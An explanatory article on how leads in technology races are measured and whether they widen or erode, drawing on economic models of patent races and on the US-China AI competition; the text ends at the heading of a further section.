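# Whether leads in technology races grow or erode

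## What a lead is and how it is measured

In a technology race, two or more firms, laboratories or states compete to develop a technology first, or to stay ahead as it improves. The competitor in front is the leader, and those behind are followers. Some races have a finish line. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of sequencing the human genome. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the Human Genome Project to be first, and the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Other races, such as those to improve computer chips or AI models, have no finish line, so people ask only who is ahead and by how much.

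How long a lead lasts matters most when the reward depends on the order of finish. Patents are the standard example, since a firm that makes a discovery a day late may earn far less than the winner, or nothing. States have more than earnings at stake. China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack, as Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in written testimony in April 2026. The American AI developer Anthropic, a competitor in the race, argues that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI and automate repression. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues more modestly that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage the technology's risks and add leverage in negotiations. The most extreme fear is that someone will gain a *decisive strategic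 advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that a government that restrains its own AI industry worries about falling behind a rival that does not, and that the rival has the same worry. These fears affect what governments do even if they are unfounded. Whether they are well founded depends on whether leads last. A lead gives only months of advantage if followers reliably close in within that time, but an early lead may decide the race if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

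### Four measures of a lead

The *level gap* is the difference between the leader's and the follower's levels on a scale of capability at one date. The *ratio* is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The *catch-up time* is how long the leader would remain ahead if it stopped improving.

On a chart of capability plotted against time, the level gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the calendar lag is the horizontal distance. The horizontal measure has a longer history in economic statistics, where Sicherl (2011) calls it "time distance" and recommends using it alongside the usual comparisons.

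These measures can give very different results, even in a simple case. Suppose the leader starts at 100 on some scale and doubles every year, and the follower takes the same path six months later. After *t* years, the leader is at 100 × 2^*t* and the follower is at 100 × 2^(*t* − ½). The ratio between them is always 2^½, or about 1.41, but the difference is about 29.3 × 2^*t*, which doubles every year. Now suppose outsiders cannot observe capability directly and rely on a test with a maximum score of 100 percent, on which a competitor at level *c* scores *c*/(*c* + 100).

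| Year | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Ratio | Calendar lag | Gap in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70.7 | 29.3 | 1.41 | 6 months | 8.6 points |
| 1 | 200 | 141.4 | 58.6 | 1.41 | 6 months | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 400 | 282.8 | 117.2 | 1.41 | 6 months | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 800 | 565.7 | 234.3 | 1.41 | 6 months | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,131.4 | 468.6 | 1.41 | 6 months | 2.2 points |

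The follower is six months behind throughout, yet the fourth column suggests that the leader is running away and the last column suggests that the race is nearly level. So a claim that a lead has grown or shrunk means little until one knows the scale. A similar difference in scale may explain the conflicting descriptions of the American lead over China in AI. The Stanford study reported in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) can be right that the lead is nearly gone, even if Chan was also right when he told Congress in the same month that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more".

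Calendar lag also has a weakness as a measure, because the significance of a six-month lag depends on how fast the technology is improving. If performance doubles every three months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4. If it doubles every year, the factor is 1.41, and if it doubles every four years, about 1.09. A follower whose lag stays constant while progress speeds up can therefore fall much further behind in performance.

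Catch-up time is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on a hypothetical in which the leader stops and the follower carries on. In the worked example it is six months, the same as the calendar lag, provided the follower needs no help from the leader. But followers often read the leader's publications, hire its staff and study its products, and this source of progress runs out as they draw level.

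In Gan's model, the follower gains a fixed amount *a* each month from its own research, plus a fraction δ of the remaining gap by copying the leader. Let *u* be the ratio of the follower's gains from copying to its gains from research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is its calendar lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. This factor is close to 1 when there is almost no copying, and it reaches 2 when copying adds 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. In that case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

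Those two figures, six months and twelve, are from Gan's main example, which takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Gan works backward from them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from the leader. In the fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time, that share is about 81 percent at the start. This result is only as good as the scenario, but the logic holds without it and has an odd implication for the calendar lag. As the follower closes in on the halted leader, the level gap shrinks towards zero while the calendar lag grows from six months to twelve, because the leader reached its final level a year earlier. When the follower draws level, the lag drops to zero.

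The level gap can also stay fixed while the catch-up time falls. Gan considers an agreed pause in which both sides stop improving their AI but keep installing computers. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after one year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two years.

### The courses a race can take

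*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) identifies two main outcomes of races in the theoretical literature. The first is *ε-preemption*, in which any head start, however small, makes the rival quit. (The Greek letter ε, epsilon, stands for an arbitrarily small quantity.) The second is *increasing dominance*, in which the follower stays in the race but the leader invests more, so the lead tends to widen. Doraszelski warns that authors use this second term in different ways, and he defines it by who invests more. That is different from who is pulling ahead, because a leader can outspend a follower that copies cheaply and still lose ground.

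*Convergence* is the opposite tendency, a gap that shrinks over time. A *steady lag* is the case in between, where the gap settles at a constant size because the forces widening and narrowing it balance. Gan's rule produces a steady lag whenever the leader advances at a constant speed that is faster than the follower could manage through its own research alone. The follower falls back when the gap is small, because it has little to copy, and gains when the gap is large, because it has more to copy. The worked example above is also a steady lag when measured by the calendar or by the ratio, but not when measured by the level gap.

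*Leapfrogging* means that a follower overtakes the leader. The standard definition comes from Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), and is narrower than everyday usage. They measure a firm's position by its expected time remaining until success if both firms bear the same costs. A follower leapfrogs when its expected time becomes the shorter one. If it makes the discovery first by luck, while still the less likely of the two to do so, it has won without leapfrogging. The distinction matters because, in their models, a follower with a fair chance of a lucky win may still give up if it has no hope of becoming the favourite.

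### States, hazards, prizes and threats

To predict the course of a race, theorists first define its *state*, which describes the competitors' positions and includes everything relevant to what they do next. Fudenberg and colleagues use a pair of numbers, each firm's accumulated research experience, while Liu uses only the difference in progress between the two firms.

Discovery involves chance, which is usually expressed as a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time of making a discovery, given that it has not yet been made. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a month will wait 20 months on average. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.6, but the probability of success within the year is 1 − e^(−0.6), about 45 percent, because each month's hazard applies only if the laboratory has not already succeeded. If a rival works independently at 10 percent a month, the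 first laboratory wins one time in three, because it contributes 5 of the combined 15 percent.

The prize also matters. In a *winner-take-all* race, the first to succeed gets everything. In a race with *shared prizes*, the others get something too, for instance because a weak patent lets them imitate. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) gives the innovator one payoff and every imitator a smaller one, and assumes that copying is instant and free. All firms work faster when the innovator's payoff rises and more slowly when the imitator's does. They keep working even in the limiting case where the two payoffs are equal, because each firm knows that its rivals may all fail and leave it nothing to imitate.

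The last tool deals with threats. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The trouble is that some of these equilibria rest on bluffs that should fool nobody. The economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store example, which Econlib uses to explain his work, shows the problem:

A chain store threatens a ruinous price war against any newcomer. If a newcomer enters anyway, the store shares the market because a price war would cost it more.

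A newcomer who thinks this through will enter. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared, Mäler called such threats empty because carrying them out is not in the player's interest. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

Without this requirement, the theory of research races could not explain why being ahead helps. Suppose the market can support only one research programme. If a firm could bind itself to continue "no matter what", even one far behind could drive the leader out. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring that each firm be willing to follow its plan from whatever state the race has reached. A follower that would lose money by continuing therefore cannot drive the leader out by promising to continue.

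### Races without a leader

Some of the best-known early models of patent races cannot show whether leads last, because no firm in them is ever ahead. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each make a single payment at the start. The payment buys a constant hazard rate, and a larger payment buys a higher one. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

A constant hazard rate means that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. If a firm's hazard rate is *h*, the probability that it goes another *t* months without success is e^(−*ht*), whether it began this morning or has been failing for ten years. Research of this kind is like a lottery in which buying more tickets this week improves the chance of winning this week, but last week's losing tickets don't help.

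Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay research costs continuously until one succeeds, on top of any initial outlay. This change reverses one of Loury's main results. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals rises, because a payment made in advance is less likely to earn its return. With running costs, each firm invests more, because rivals make staying in an undecided race less valuable, so a firm gains more by ending it now. The reversal has no bearing on leads, because the hazard rate in Lee and Wilde's model depends only on current spending.

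Reinganum's firms build up knowledge, but she assumes that every new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that brings success. A firm with a large stock of knowledge therefore has the same chance of success tomorrow as a firm with none, if both work equally hard tomorrow. In equilibrium, their effort depends only on the date. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that games of this type are not races, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

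Doraszelski's formula for the hazard rate makes the missing ingredient easy to see:

*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

Here *u* is the firm's current research effort and *z* is the knowledge it has accumulated. λ and γ set how much each contributes, and ψ sets whether more knowledge brings rising or falling returns. If γ is zero, the second term disappears and the race is memoryless. If γ is above zero, a firm that knows more has a better chance of succeeding today than a rival making the same effort, so it makes sense to call that firm the leader. At the other extreme, the hazard rate in Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model depends only on experience. Every active firm gains experience at the same speed, so the firm that starts first stays ahead for as long as it keeps working.

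## How a small head start can make a rival give up

In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that starts only slightly later than its rival gives up, even though its chance of success is almost as good.

In the model, two firms that are equally good at research compete for a patent worth *V*. An active firm spends a fixed amount *c* per unit of time. Its hazard rate μ(ω) rises with its experience ω, the time it has spent on research, so its expected profit per unit of time is μ(ω)*V* − *c*. This is negative at first, when the firm knows too little to have much chance of success, but the experience it gains while losing money makes later research profitable.

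Fudenberg and colleagues then assume that the race is profitable for only one firm. A firm working alone expects to make money over the whole project. If two firms start from nothing and never quit, each expects to lose money, because each pays for the unprofitable early period and may lose the prize to the other. Each firm can see how much experience the other has, and a firm that stops cannot come back. Their Proposition 1 is that, if one firm starts before the other, this game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The late firm drops out at once, however short the head start (ε-preemption), and the early firm works until it succeeds.

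### A head start of one month

A simplified example with no discounting shows why. The prize is 100 and research costs 30 a year. The hazard rate is zero during a firm's first year of research and 0.5 a year after that.

A firm working alone spends 30 in the first year. It then needs two more years on average, at a cost of 60, so its expected profit is 100 − 90 = 10. If two firms start together and never quit, each spends 30 in the first year. Their combined hazard rate is then 1 a year, so the race lasts one more year on average and costs each firm another 30. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected profit of 50 − 60 = −10.

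Now one firm starts a month before the other. Neither would want to begin a race against a rival that never quits, but continuing becomes more attractive the longer a firm has been at work, because the money it has already spent no longer affects the decision. The leader would break even in such a race once it had about 3.7 months of experience. It would then have 8.3 months of research left before it could succeed, costing 20.8, and would expect to earn 20.8 afterwards. The follower would need about 4.3 months of experience, because for one month the leader can already succeed and the follower cannot. When the leader reaches 3.7 months, the follower has only 2.7.

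The argument runs backward from that moment:

1. At 3.7 months the leader will carry on whatever the follower does, since it no longer expects a loss even in a fight to the finish.
2. The follower can work this out. With 2.7 months of experience it would lose about 4 on average by continuing against a leader that will not quit, so it quits.
3. In the weeks before, the leader knows that the follower will be gone by the 3.7-month point at the latest. It can look forward to finishing the project alone, which is profitable, so it does not quit in those weeks either.
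4. On its first day, therefore, the follower faces a leader that will never quit. Holding out until the 3.7-month point would cost it 6.7 and gain it nothing, and fighting to the finish would cost it about 10.8 on average. It quits at once.

If the follower stayed to the end, it would win about 48 percent of the time. If the leader's head start were one day instead of one month, the follower would win 49.9 percent of the time, but it would still quit. An even chance at this prize is not worth the cost of a full research programme. One firm has to drop out, and it is the follower because the leader will be the first to reach the point where it would no longer quit.

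Fudenberg and colleagues' proof covers any hazard rate that rises continuously with experience. They write Ω(ω) for the experience a firm needs to break even in a race that neither firm quits, against a rival with experience ω. While both firms work, each gains a month of experience every month, but the experience it needs rises by less than a month, so both move towards breaking even and the leader gets there first.

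The proof that no other equilibrium exists is by contradiction. If the leader might quit at some date, there would be a last date on which it could do so, and after that it would stay for good. The follower, which is further from breaking even, would then quit on that date for certain. But then the leader would be foolish to quit a moment earlier, when it is about to have the race to itself, so no such date can exist.

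### Who counts as ahead

The idea that a tiny advantage could make rivals give up came from models in which luck plays no part. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, treat a patent race as an auction in which every bidder forfeits its bid. The firm that spends most on research innovates first and takes the patent. Vickers (1985) goes through the model in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*. If the firms bid at the same time, no set of definite bids is stable. A losing bidder would rather have bid nothing, but if everyone else bids nothing, the winner would rather have bid less. Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoid this problem by letting an active firm bid before any potential entrant. The active firm then bids the full value of the patent, and the others bid zero.

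Fudenberg and colleagues describe the leader in this early work as a monopolist. On Vickers's account, this monopolist makes no profit because it has to spend the whole prize to keep the others out. The leader in the one-month example does much better, keeping the full 10 that a firm with no rivals would expect.

Vickers also objects that too much depends on who bids first. Suppose an established firm values the patent more than a challenger does. If the established firm bids first, it must bid all that the patent is worth to the challenger. If the challenger bids first, it bids nothing, because it knows the established firm would top any reasonable bid. The established firm then wins for next to nothing. It is odd for a model of a race to reward the firm that moves second.

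*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) deals with this by having two players take turns. Each starts some distance from a finishing line and decides on each turn how much to spend on moving closer. There is still no luck, but the players may differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future and how far a given amount of spending moves them.

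The race can be solved by working backward from the finishing line. Each player has a maximum distance it can cover in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If both players are within their maximum distances of the line, whoever moves next finishes. If only player A is, B cannot profitably finish on this turn, and if B moved close enough to finish on its next turn, A would finish first. B therefore gives up, and A proceeds at its own pace. These positions near the line are safe for A. The same reasoning then applies to positions from which a player could afford to jump to a safe position and go on to finish, and it repeats for positions farther back.

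A is safe in some positions and B in others. Harris and Vickers call the areas in between trigger zones, where whichever player has the next turn advances far enough to be safe and the other gives up. Under certain conditions on the cost of progress, these zones shrink to a line as the turns get shorter, so almost every starting position determines the winner.

In one case that Vickers works out, a player's speed equals its rate of spending raised to a power η between 0 and 1. If A is at distance *X* from the finish and B at distance *Y*, and they discount the future equally, the dividing line is

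*Y*/*X* = (*V*<sub>B</sub>/*V*<sub>A</sub>)^η

where *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the values they put on the prize. With η = ½, a player that values the prize four times as highly as its rival is the one in control unless the rival is less than half as far from the finish. So the player that is literally behind may be the one that makes the other quit.

Established firms often have more at stake than newcomers. If a newcomer wins a patent that lets it into a monopolist's market, the two firms must share that market, and together they usually earn less than the monopolist did alone. The monopolist therefore stands to lose more than the newcomer stands to gain. It may also have a sales network that the newcomer would have to build.

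A monopolist that only wants to keep others out need not do any research. Vickers analyses this case separately and finds that when the monopolist is safe, neither side does research and nobody makes the discovery, even if the challenger could have made it profitably on its own. Harris and Vickers find that the winner of the standard race does finish, but usually at the pace it would have chosen without a rival. A rival affects that pace only at the start, if at all.

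### When the follower stays

Fudenberg and colleagues call ε-preemption an extreme case, and it takes only modest changes to the assumptions to keep a follower in the race.

A larger prize makes a lead less decisive, at least where costs do not rise to match. In the one-month example, nobody enters if the prize is below 90, and the race has room for only one firm if it is between 90 and 120. If the prize is 130, two firms that start together each expect to gain 5, and a follower one month behind still expects to gain about 3.6, so it stays in the race. The leader would have to be more than about four and a half months ahead to drive it out.

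A prize for second place can also keep a follower in the race, if a firm must stay to the end to collect it. In the example, a second prize of about 21 is enough to keep a follower who is one month behind from giving up. Liu finds that a sponsor with a fixed budget should give all of it to the winner only when the budget is small.

The outcome can change if a firm that has dropped out can still copy the winner, because quitting then becomes more attractive to the leader too. A leader with one month of work done expects 12.5 from finishing the project alone. If copying were worth 15, it would rather let the other firm do the research, and so would the follower. Either firm could then quit, so the head start no longer determines which one does.

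In the model, a firm that quits the race cannot return. Even without this rule, a firm that paused while its rival carried on would only fall further behind, and Fudenberg and colleagues say they could drop the rule in a version with separate periods and a fixed last date. They need it because their race has no fixed end. In open-ended games, players can base their actions on what others did earlier, which can support outcomes that backward reasoning would otherwise exclude. Outside the model, a leader can still lose to a rival that has only paused if the leader's own programme runs into trouble.

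The assumption of fixed effort also matters less than it seems. Harris and Vickers let both players choose their speed, and the weaker one still gives up because the stronger one can speed up in reply. The threat works only if the prize is worth more to the stronger player than the cost of speeding up. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004) gives an example in which two players are each three steps from the finish and the prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each of them. On each turn, a player can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 4. The player who moves first takes three single steps, for a total cost of 3. The other never moves, because the first player would respond to a step by taking two and winning.

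Now suppose the first player may never owe more than 3. It can still pay for the three single steps it would have taken, but not for the double step it would have threatened. Working backward through this version gives the opposite result, in which the first player never moves and the second one wins. Osborne concludes more generally that a debt limit can change the outcome even if the player would never have reached it. A leader may therefore need access to money it never spends in order to keep a rival out.

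The leader also has to notice the challenge in time. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a close follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Fudenberg and colleagues show in another model that such a follower may stay in the race. As the delay approaches zero, so does the lead needed to drive the follower out.

A firm can see a rival's progress without knowing how good the rival is. In the models so far, each player knows the other's costs and can calculate exactly when the other will refuse to quit. Osborne suggests that a player who is unsure of its opponent's costs may keep going as long as it is optimistic, even while the opponent is active. Similarly, Fudenberg and colleagues say that if firms differ in efficiency in ways rivals cannot see, several may begin, and the weaker ones leave as the race goes on. Followers can still learn something from a lead in such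 a race, but they need time to find out whether it reflects ability.

Firms may also be unsure how hard the discovery is, as in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991). When a rival completes an intermediate step, the follower falls further behind but also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. The leader's success can therefore encourage the follower to continue. This can't happen in the one-month example, because both firms know the hazard rate from the start.

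Whether the follower can get in front matters most. Liu keeps several of the assumptions that seem to favour the leader: progress is visible, quitting is final and, in his basic model, the winner takes everything. He also lets only the firm in front succeed at any given moment, which removes the follower's chance of a lucky win from behind. But he allows each firm to switch to a risky line of research that may throw it forward or set it back. A follower that is not too far behind now stays and takes the gamble, even if the risky line is slower on average than the safe one. The follower in the one-month example had a 48 percent chance of winning but quit because it could never overtake a leader that kept working. Liu's follower cannot win while it is behind, but it stays because it might soon get ahead. As the risk in the gamble shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower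 will stay, and ε-preemption returns.

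## How a follower can jump ahead

A follower can get in front by pursuing a risky line of research, getting lucky in an early stage of the work, or making progress before the leader notices. A change of technology can also help the follower by making the leader's experience worthless.

### Luck in an early stage

Fudenberg and colleagues' second model splits the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and the development of a patentable design. As before, the firms are equally able, one starts earlier, and only one can compete profitably. A firm must finish stage one before starting stage two, and its rival learns immediately when it has finished stage one. The hazard rate rises with experience in stage one and is constant in stage two.

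Suppose the patent is worth 100, each stage costs 30 a year, and the hazard rate in stage two is 0.5 a year. A firm alone in stage two needs two years on average, so its position is worth 100 − 60 = 40. If both firms are in stage two, each position is worth 50 − 30 = 20. In stage one, the leader has reached the maximum hazard rate of 1 a year, while the follower has less experience and a hazard rate of 0.9.

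If neither firm ever quit, the leader would expect to lose about 5 and the follower about 8. But once one firm finishes stage one, the other has no reason to go on. Staying in stage one would cost it 30 a year, and its expected gain would be at most 20 a year, because its hazard rate is at most 1 and the position it would reach is worth 20. The first firm to finish stage one therefore has no rival for the rest of the race, which makes finishing first worth 40. The follower's hazard rate is 0.9, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 40 − 30 = 6 a year while both firms are in stage one. That lasts 1/1.9 years on average, so the follower's expected profit is about 3.2 and it stays in the race. It has a 47 percent chance of finishing stage one first, in which case the original leader quits.

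Neither firm in this example could ever learn enough in stage one to make it worth continuing against a rival in stage two. In other cases it could, and Proposition 2 covers both possibilities. Let ω̄ be the experience at which a firm still in stage one would carry on even though its rival had finished. The leader quits only if the follower finishes stage one before the leader's experience reaches ω̄. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the follower does one of three things:

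1. It quits at the start, as under ε-preemption.
2. It works until the leader's experience reaches ω̄, and quits then if neither firm has finished stage one.
3. It keeps working past that date.

In the second and third cases, the follower also quits if the leader finishes stage one while the follower's own experience is below ω̄.

The second case arises because a breakthrough by the follower is worth less if it comes late. Before the leader's experience reaches ω̄, a breakthrough makes the leader drop out. After that, the leader would stay in the race, and the follower would still have to compete to win. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a race for a patent that will lose its value on a known date, when a substitute product arrives.

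These results also depend on firms working at a fixed pace. If firms could work harder at will, and could spend as much on the extra effort as finishing stage one is worth, the smallest head start could again decide the race.

### Work the leader cannot see

In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, each firm needs a certain number of steps to finish, and luck plays no part in the discovery itself. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost of one. It knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing in this one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie.

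According to Proposition 3, a follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader finishes at the cheap pace. A follower one step behind chooses at random between quitting and taking a double step, if the end is near enough, while the leader chooses at random between a single and a double step. When the firms are level, both take double steps near the end and choose at random farther from it.

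In this example, the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader is two steps from the end and the follower is three. The table shows the payoff each can expect, with the leader's first.

| | Follower quits | Follower takes a double step |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes a single step | 18, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Leader takes a double step | 17, 0 | 17, −3 |

A leader that takes a double step finishes at once and keeps 20 − 3 = 17, whatever the follower does. If the leader takes a single step and the follower has quit, the leader needs one more single step and keeps 20 − 2 = 18.

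In the remaining case, the follower draws level and both firms are one step from the end. One step is enough to finish, but a firm that takes two beats a firm that takes one, so both take two, pay 3 and have an equal chance of winning the prize. Being level is therefore worth an expected 10 − 3 = 7 to each firm. The leader has already paid 1 to get there and the follower 3, so their expected payoffs are 6 and 4.

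No pair of definite choices is stable. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take a single step, but then the follower would do better to take a double step. The leader would want to answer that with a double step of its own, and the follower would then prefer to quit. In equilibrium, each firm's probabilities leave the other indifferent:

- If the leader takes a single step with probability *p*, the follower pays 3 for a chance *p* of a position worth 7. It is indifferent when 7*p* = 3, so *p* = 3/7.
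- If the follower quits with probability *q*, the leader is indifferent when 17 = 18*q* + 6(1 − *q*), so *q* = 11/12.

The follower draws level only if it takes a double step while the leader takes a single one. The probability of this is 1/12 × 3/7 = 1/28. Even then, it wins only half the time.

The follower's expected profit is zero, and it tries to catch up only one time in twelve. That is still enough to make the leader take the expensive double step four times in seven.

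With a larger prize, a follower one step behind will try to catch up from farther from the end. Fudenberg and colleagues add that a larger prize raises the follower's expected effort and the chance of leapfrogging, but their formula implies that it lowers both at a given position. With a prize of 40 in the example, the follower quits with probability 21/22 and draws level about once in 125 races. The leader has more to lose from being caught, so a smaller risk is enough to make it hurry.

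The delay determines how far behind a follower can be and still compete. Suppose firms see each other's work twice as often, and can do half as much in each period at half the cost. A follower then stays in the race only if it is no more than half a step behind. Halving the delay again would halve this distance, which is why ε-preemption returns as the delay shrinks to zero.

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies races in which progress stays secret until somebody patents. Each firm's innovation gains value by random amounts at random times. A firm can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has, and patenting first always pays more than coming second. Firms pay to continue because a better innovation earns more.

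In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani analyse, a firm patents as soon as its innovation is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. A firm knows only that its rival has not patented yet. As time passes, the rival has probably made more improvements and is more likely to be one improvement away from patenting, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable innovation.

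Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under some technical conditions, the race would be shorter on average if the firms could see each other's progress. One firm would patent something modest to avoid being beaten, so the other would patent something even more modest. Secrecy therefore gives a follower more time to take the lead through a lucky improvement. But at least when both firms work on the same project and follow the same rule, the follower cannot win while it is still behind, because the first firm to reach the threshold always has the better innovation.

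Secrecy can also keep a follower from giving up. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) analyses a contest in which the prize goes to the first competitor to make two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader already has one but tends to put off work because it gives too much weight to immediate costs. It starts work sooner if it learns that the follower has made a breakthrough too. A breakthrough is therefore worth more to the follower if the leader does not learn of it, and Chen and Liu find that the follower never gives up earlier when its first breakthrough stays hidden than when the leader learns of it.

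Firms may hide their progress for the same reason. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can develop a product with the technology they have or look for a faster one. When firms see a rival find a faster technology, they put more of their resources into finishing with what they have. Kim and Poggi find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing such discoveries.

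### Long shots

A follower can also take risks that the leader can see, as in Liu's model, where only the firm in front can make the discovery. The safe line of research moves a firm forward by one unit a year. The risky line moves it forward by an average of 1 + π units a year, with a standard deviation of σ.

A follower that stays in this contest never takes the safe line of research. If it did, the leader could do the same and keep its lead, and the follower would be paying for research that could never win. A riskier line is attractive, even if it is slower on average, because the follower can take the lead if it goes well and can quit and stop paying if it doesn't.

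How far a follower can fall behind before it quits depends on the size of its gamble, σ. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 30 a year, and the firm in front has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, with no discounting. The risky line is as fast on average as the safe one, and σ is 1. In about one year in six, a firm on the risky line ends up behind where it started, and in another one in six it makes at least two years' worth of ordinary progress. Solving Liu's equations for this case shows that the follower stays in until it is about eight months of ordinary progress behind. If σ is 0.5, it quits at about four months.

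A larger prize makes the follower stay longer, and a slower risky line makes it quit sooner. A higher hazard rate for the leader makes being in front more profitable but gives the follower less time to get there. Liu finds that the first effect is stronger when the hazard rate is low and the second when it is high.

The leader's response depends on how fast the risky line of research is. If it is no faster on average than the safe line, the leader stays on the safe line, because it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by extending its lead. If the follower overtakes it, the two swap roles and the old leader switches to the risky line. If the risky line is much faster, both firms always take it for its speed.

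In between, the leader chooses the safe line while the follower is close but switches to the risky one when the follower is about to quit, because a lucky jump would then end the contest and a setback would still leave the leader well ahead. In the example, this applies when the risky line is up to about 21 percent faster on average than the safe one.

The basic pattern holds even when no one can quit. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, two players choose only how much risk to take, and both stay to the end. If they are patient, they play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

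Liu assumes that the two firms' gambles are independent. If the leader can instead make the same gamble as the follower, and the two succeed or fail together, the gamble cannot close the gap. Cabral (2000) models this possibility in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*. Two firms with the same budget choose between two lines of research, each with some chance of moving a firm one step forward. If they choose the same line, both move or neither does. Cabral's example is a pair of laboratories looking for a better superconductor, where success depends on the ceramic they choose and not on which laboratory tests it.

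The leader wants to choose the same line as the follower, and the follower wants to choose a different one. If the lines are equally good, both firms choose at random. If one line is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the follower less than half. The follower accepts a worse line to be different, so on average the gap widens, even though both firms spend the same. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat "covers" the one behind by matching its course.

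The follower can still overtake through luck in this model, but it is unlikely to. Cabral's main result holds when the lead is large and the two lines are nearly equal. If one line is much better, both firms take it and the gap stays the same. He suspects that competition among more than two firms is more complicated, since a leader cannot match several rivals if they choose different lines. He also conjectures that the leader would do even better if it could see the follower's choice before making its own. If so, a follower planning a long shot has good reason to keep it secret.

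### When old experience loses its value

A leader's experience may become worthless if the technology changes. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offer a theory of how this could let one country overtake another.

In their model, workers become more productive as their country gains experience with a technology, but the gains get smaller as the technology matures. The leading country has more experience and pays higher wages. Then a new technology arrives. Workers with equal experience of both technologies produce more with the new one, but at first, beginners using it produce less than experts using the old one.

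Suppose workers in the leading country each make 100 units with the old technology and earn 50 percent more than workers in the other country. Beginners with the new technology make only 80 units each, so firms in the leading country have no reason to switch. In the other country, making 100 units with the new technology costs 1.25 times a local worker's wage. Making them in the leading country with the old technology costs 1.5 times that wage. The new technology therefore starts in the country that is behind. Productivity there rises quickly because the new technology has much more room for improvement. If it passes 100 while the old technology can improve little further, the country that was behind takes the lead.

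Brezis and colleagues assume that what one firm learns spreads to every firm in its country. Each firm in the leading country would therefore rather let others take the temporary losses needed to learn the new technology, so none of them switches. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might do better by subsidising the technology early.

The theory requires four conditions: the difference in wages must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, old experience must be of little use with it, and it must eventually be much better. The wage difference lets the follower adopt the new technology first. If wages were equal in the example, the new technology would not be profitable in either country. Finding out how often all four conditions hold requires studying the history of industries and states.

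A leading firm that keeps what it learns to itself loses its advantage if a new technology puts every firm back to zero experience, but it can still be the first to start again. In Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model, a one-day head start with the new technology would then be enough to make the others quit.

### Why a chance of winning is not enough

In the two-stage example, a follower's odds of winning are a poor guide to whether it will compete. If neither firm ever quit, the follower would win about 48 percent of the time, with an average loss of about 8. When finishing stage one drives the other firm out, the follower wins slightly less often, about 47 percent of the time, but expects to gain 3.2. It expects to spend less on the race because its rival will leave if it gets in front.

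A follower can jump ahead only if it has a chance of becoming the favourite, because otherwise it quits. When effort is hidden, a follower two steps behind quits because it cannot catch up before the leader notices. In Liu's model, the follower quits when a gamble is too unlikely to put it ahead in time. The need for such a chance applies only to races with room for one firm, since in other races a large enough prize can support a follower that never gets ahead. It also does not apply to the firms in Brezis and colleagues' model, which adopt the new technology because it is immediately profitable, whether or not their country ever takes the lead.

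Where the condition applies, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower that is too far behind gives up. The distance at which it gives up depends on how much luck is involved in the early stages, how long the leader takes to notice a challenge, and how large a gamble the follower can make without the leader copying it.

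## Whether the leader or the follower tries harder

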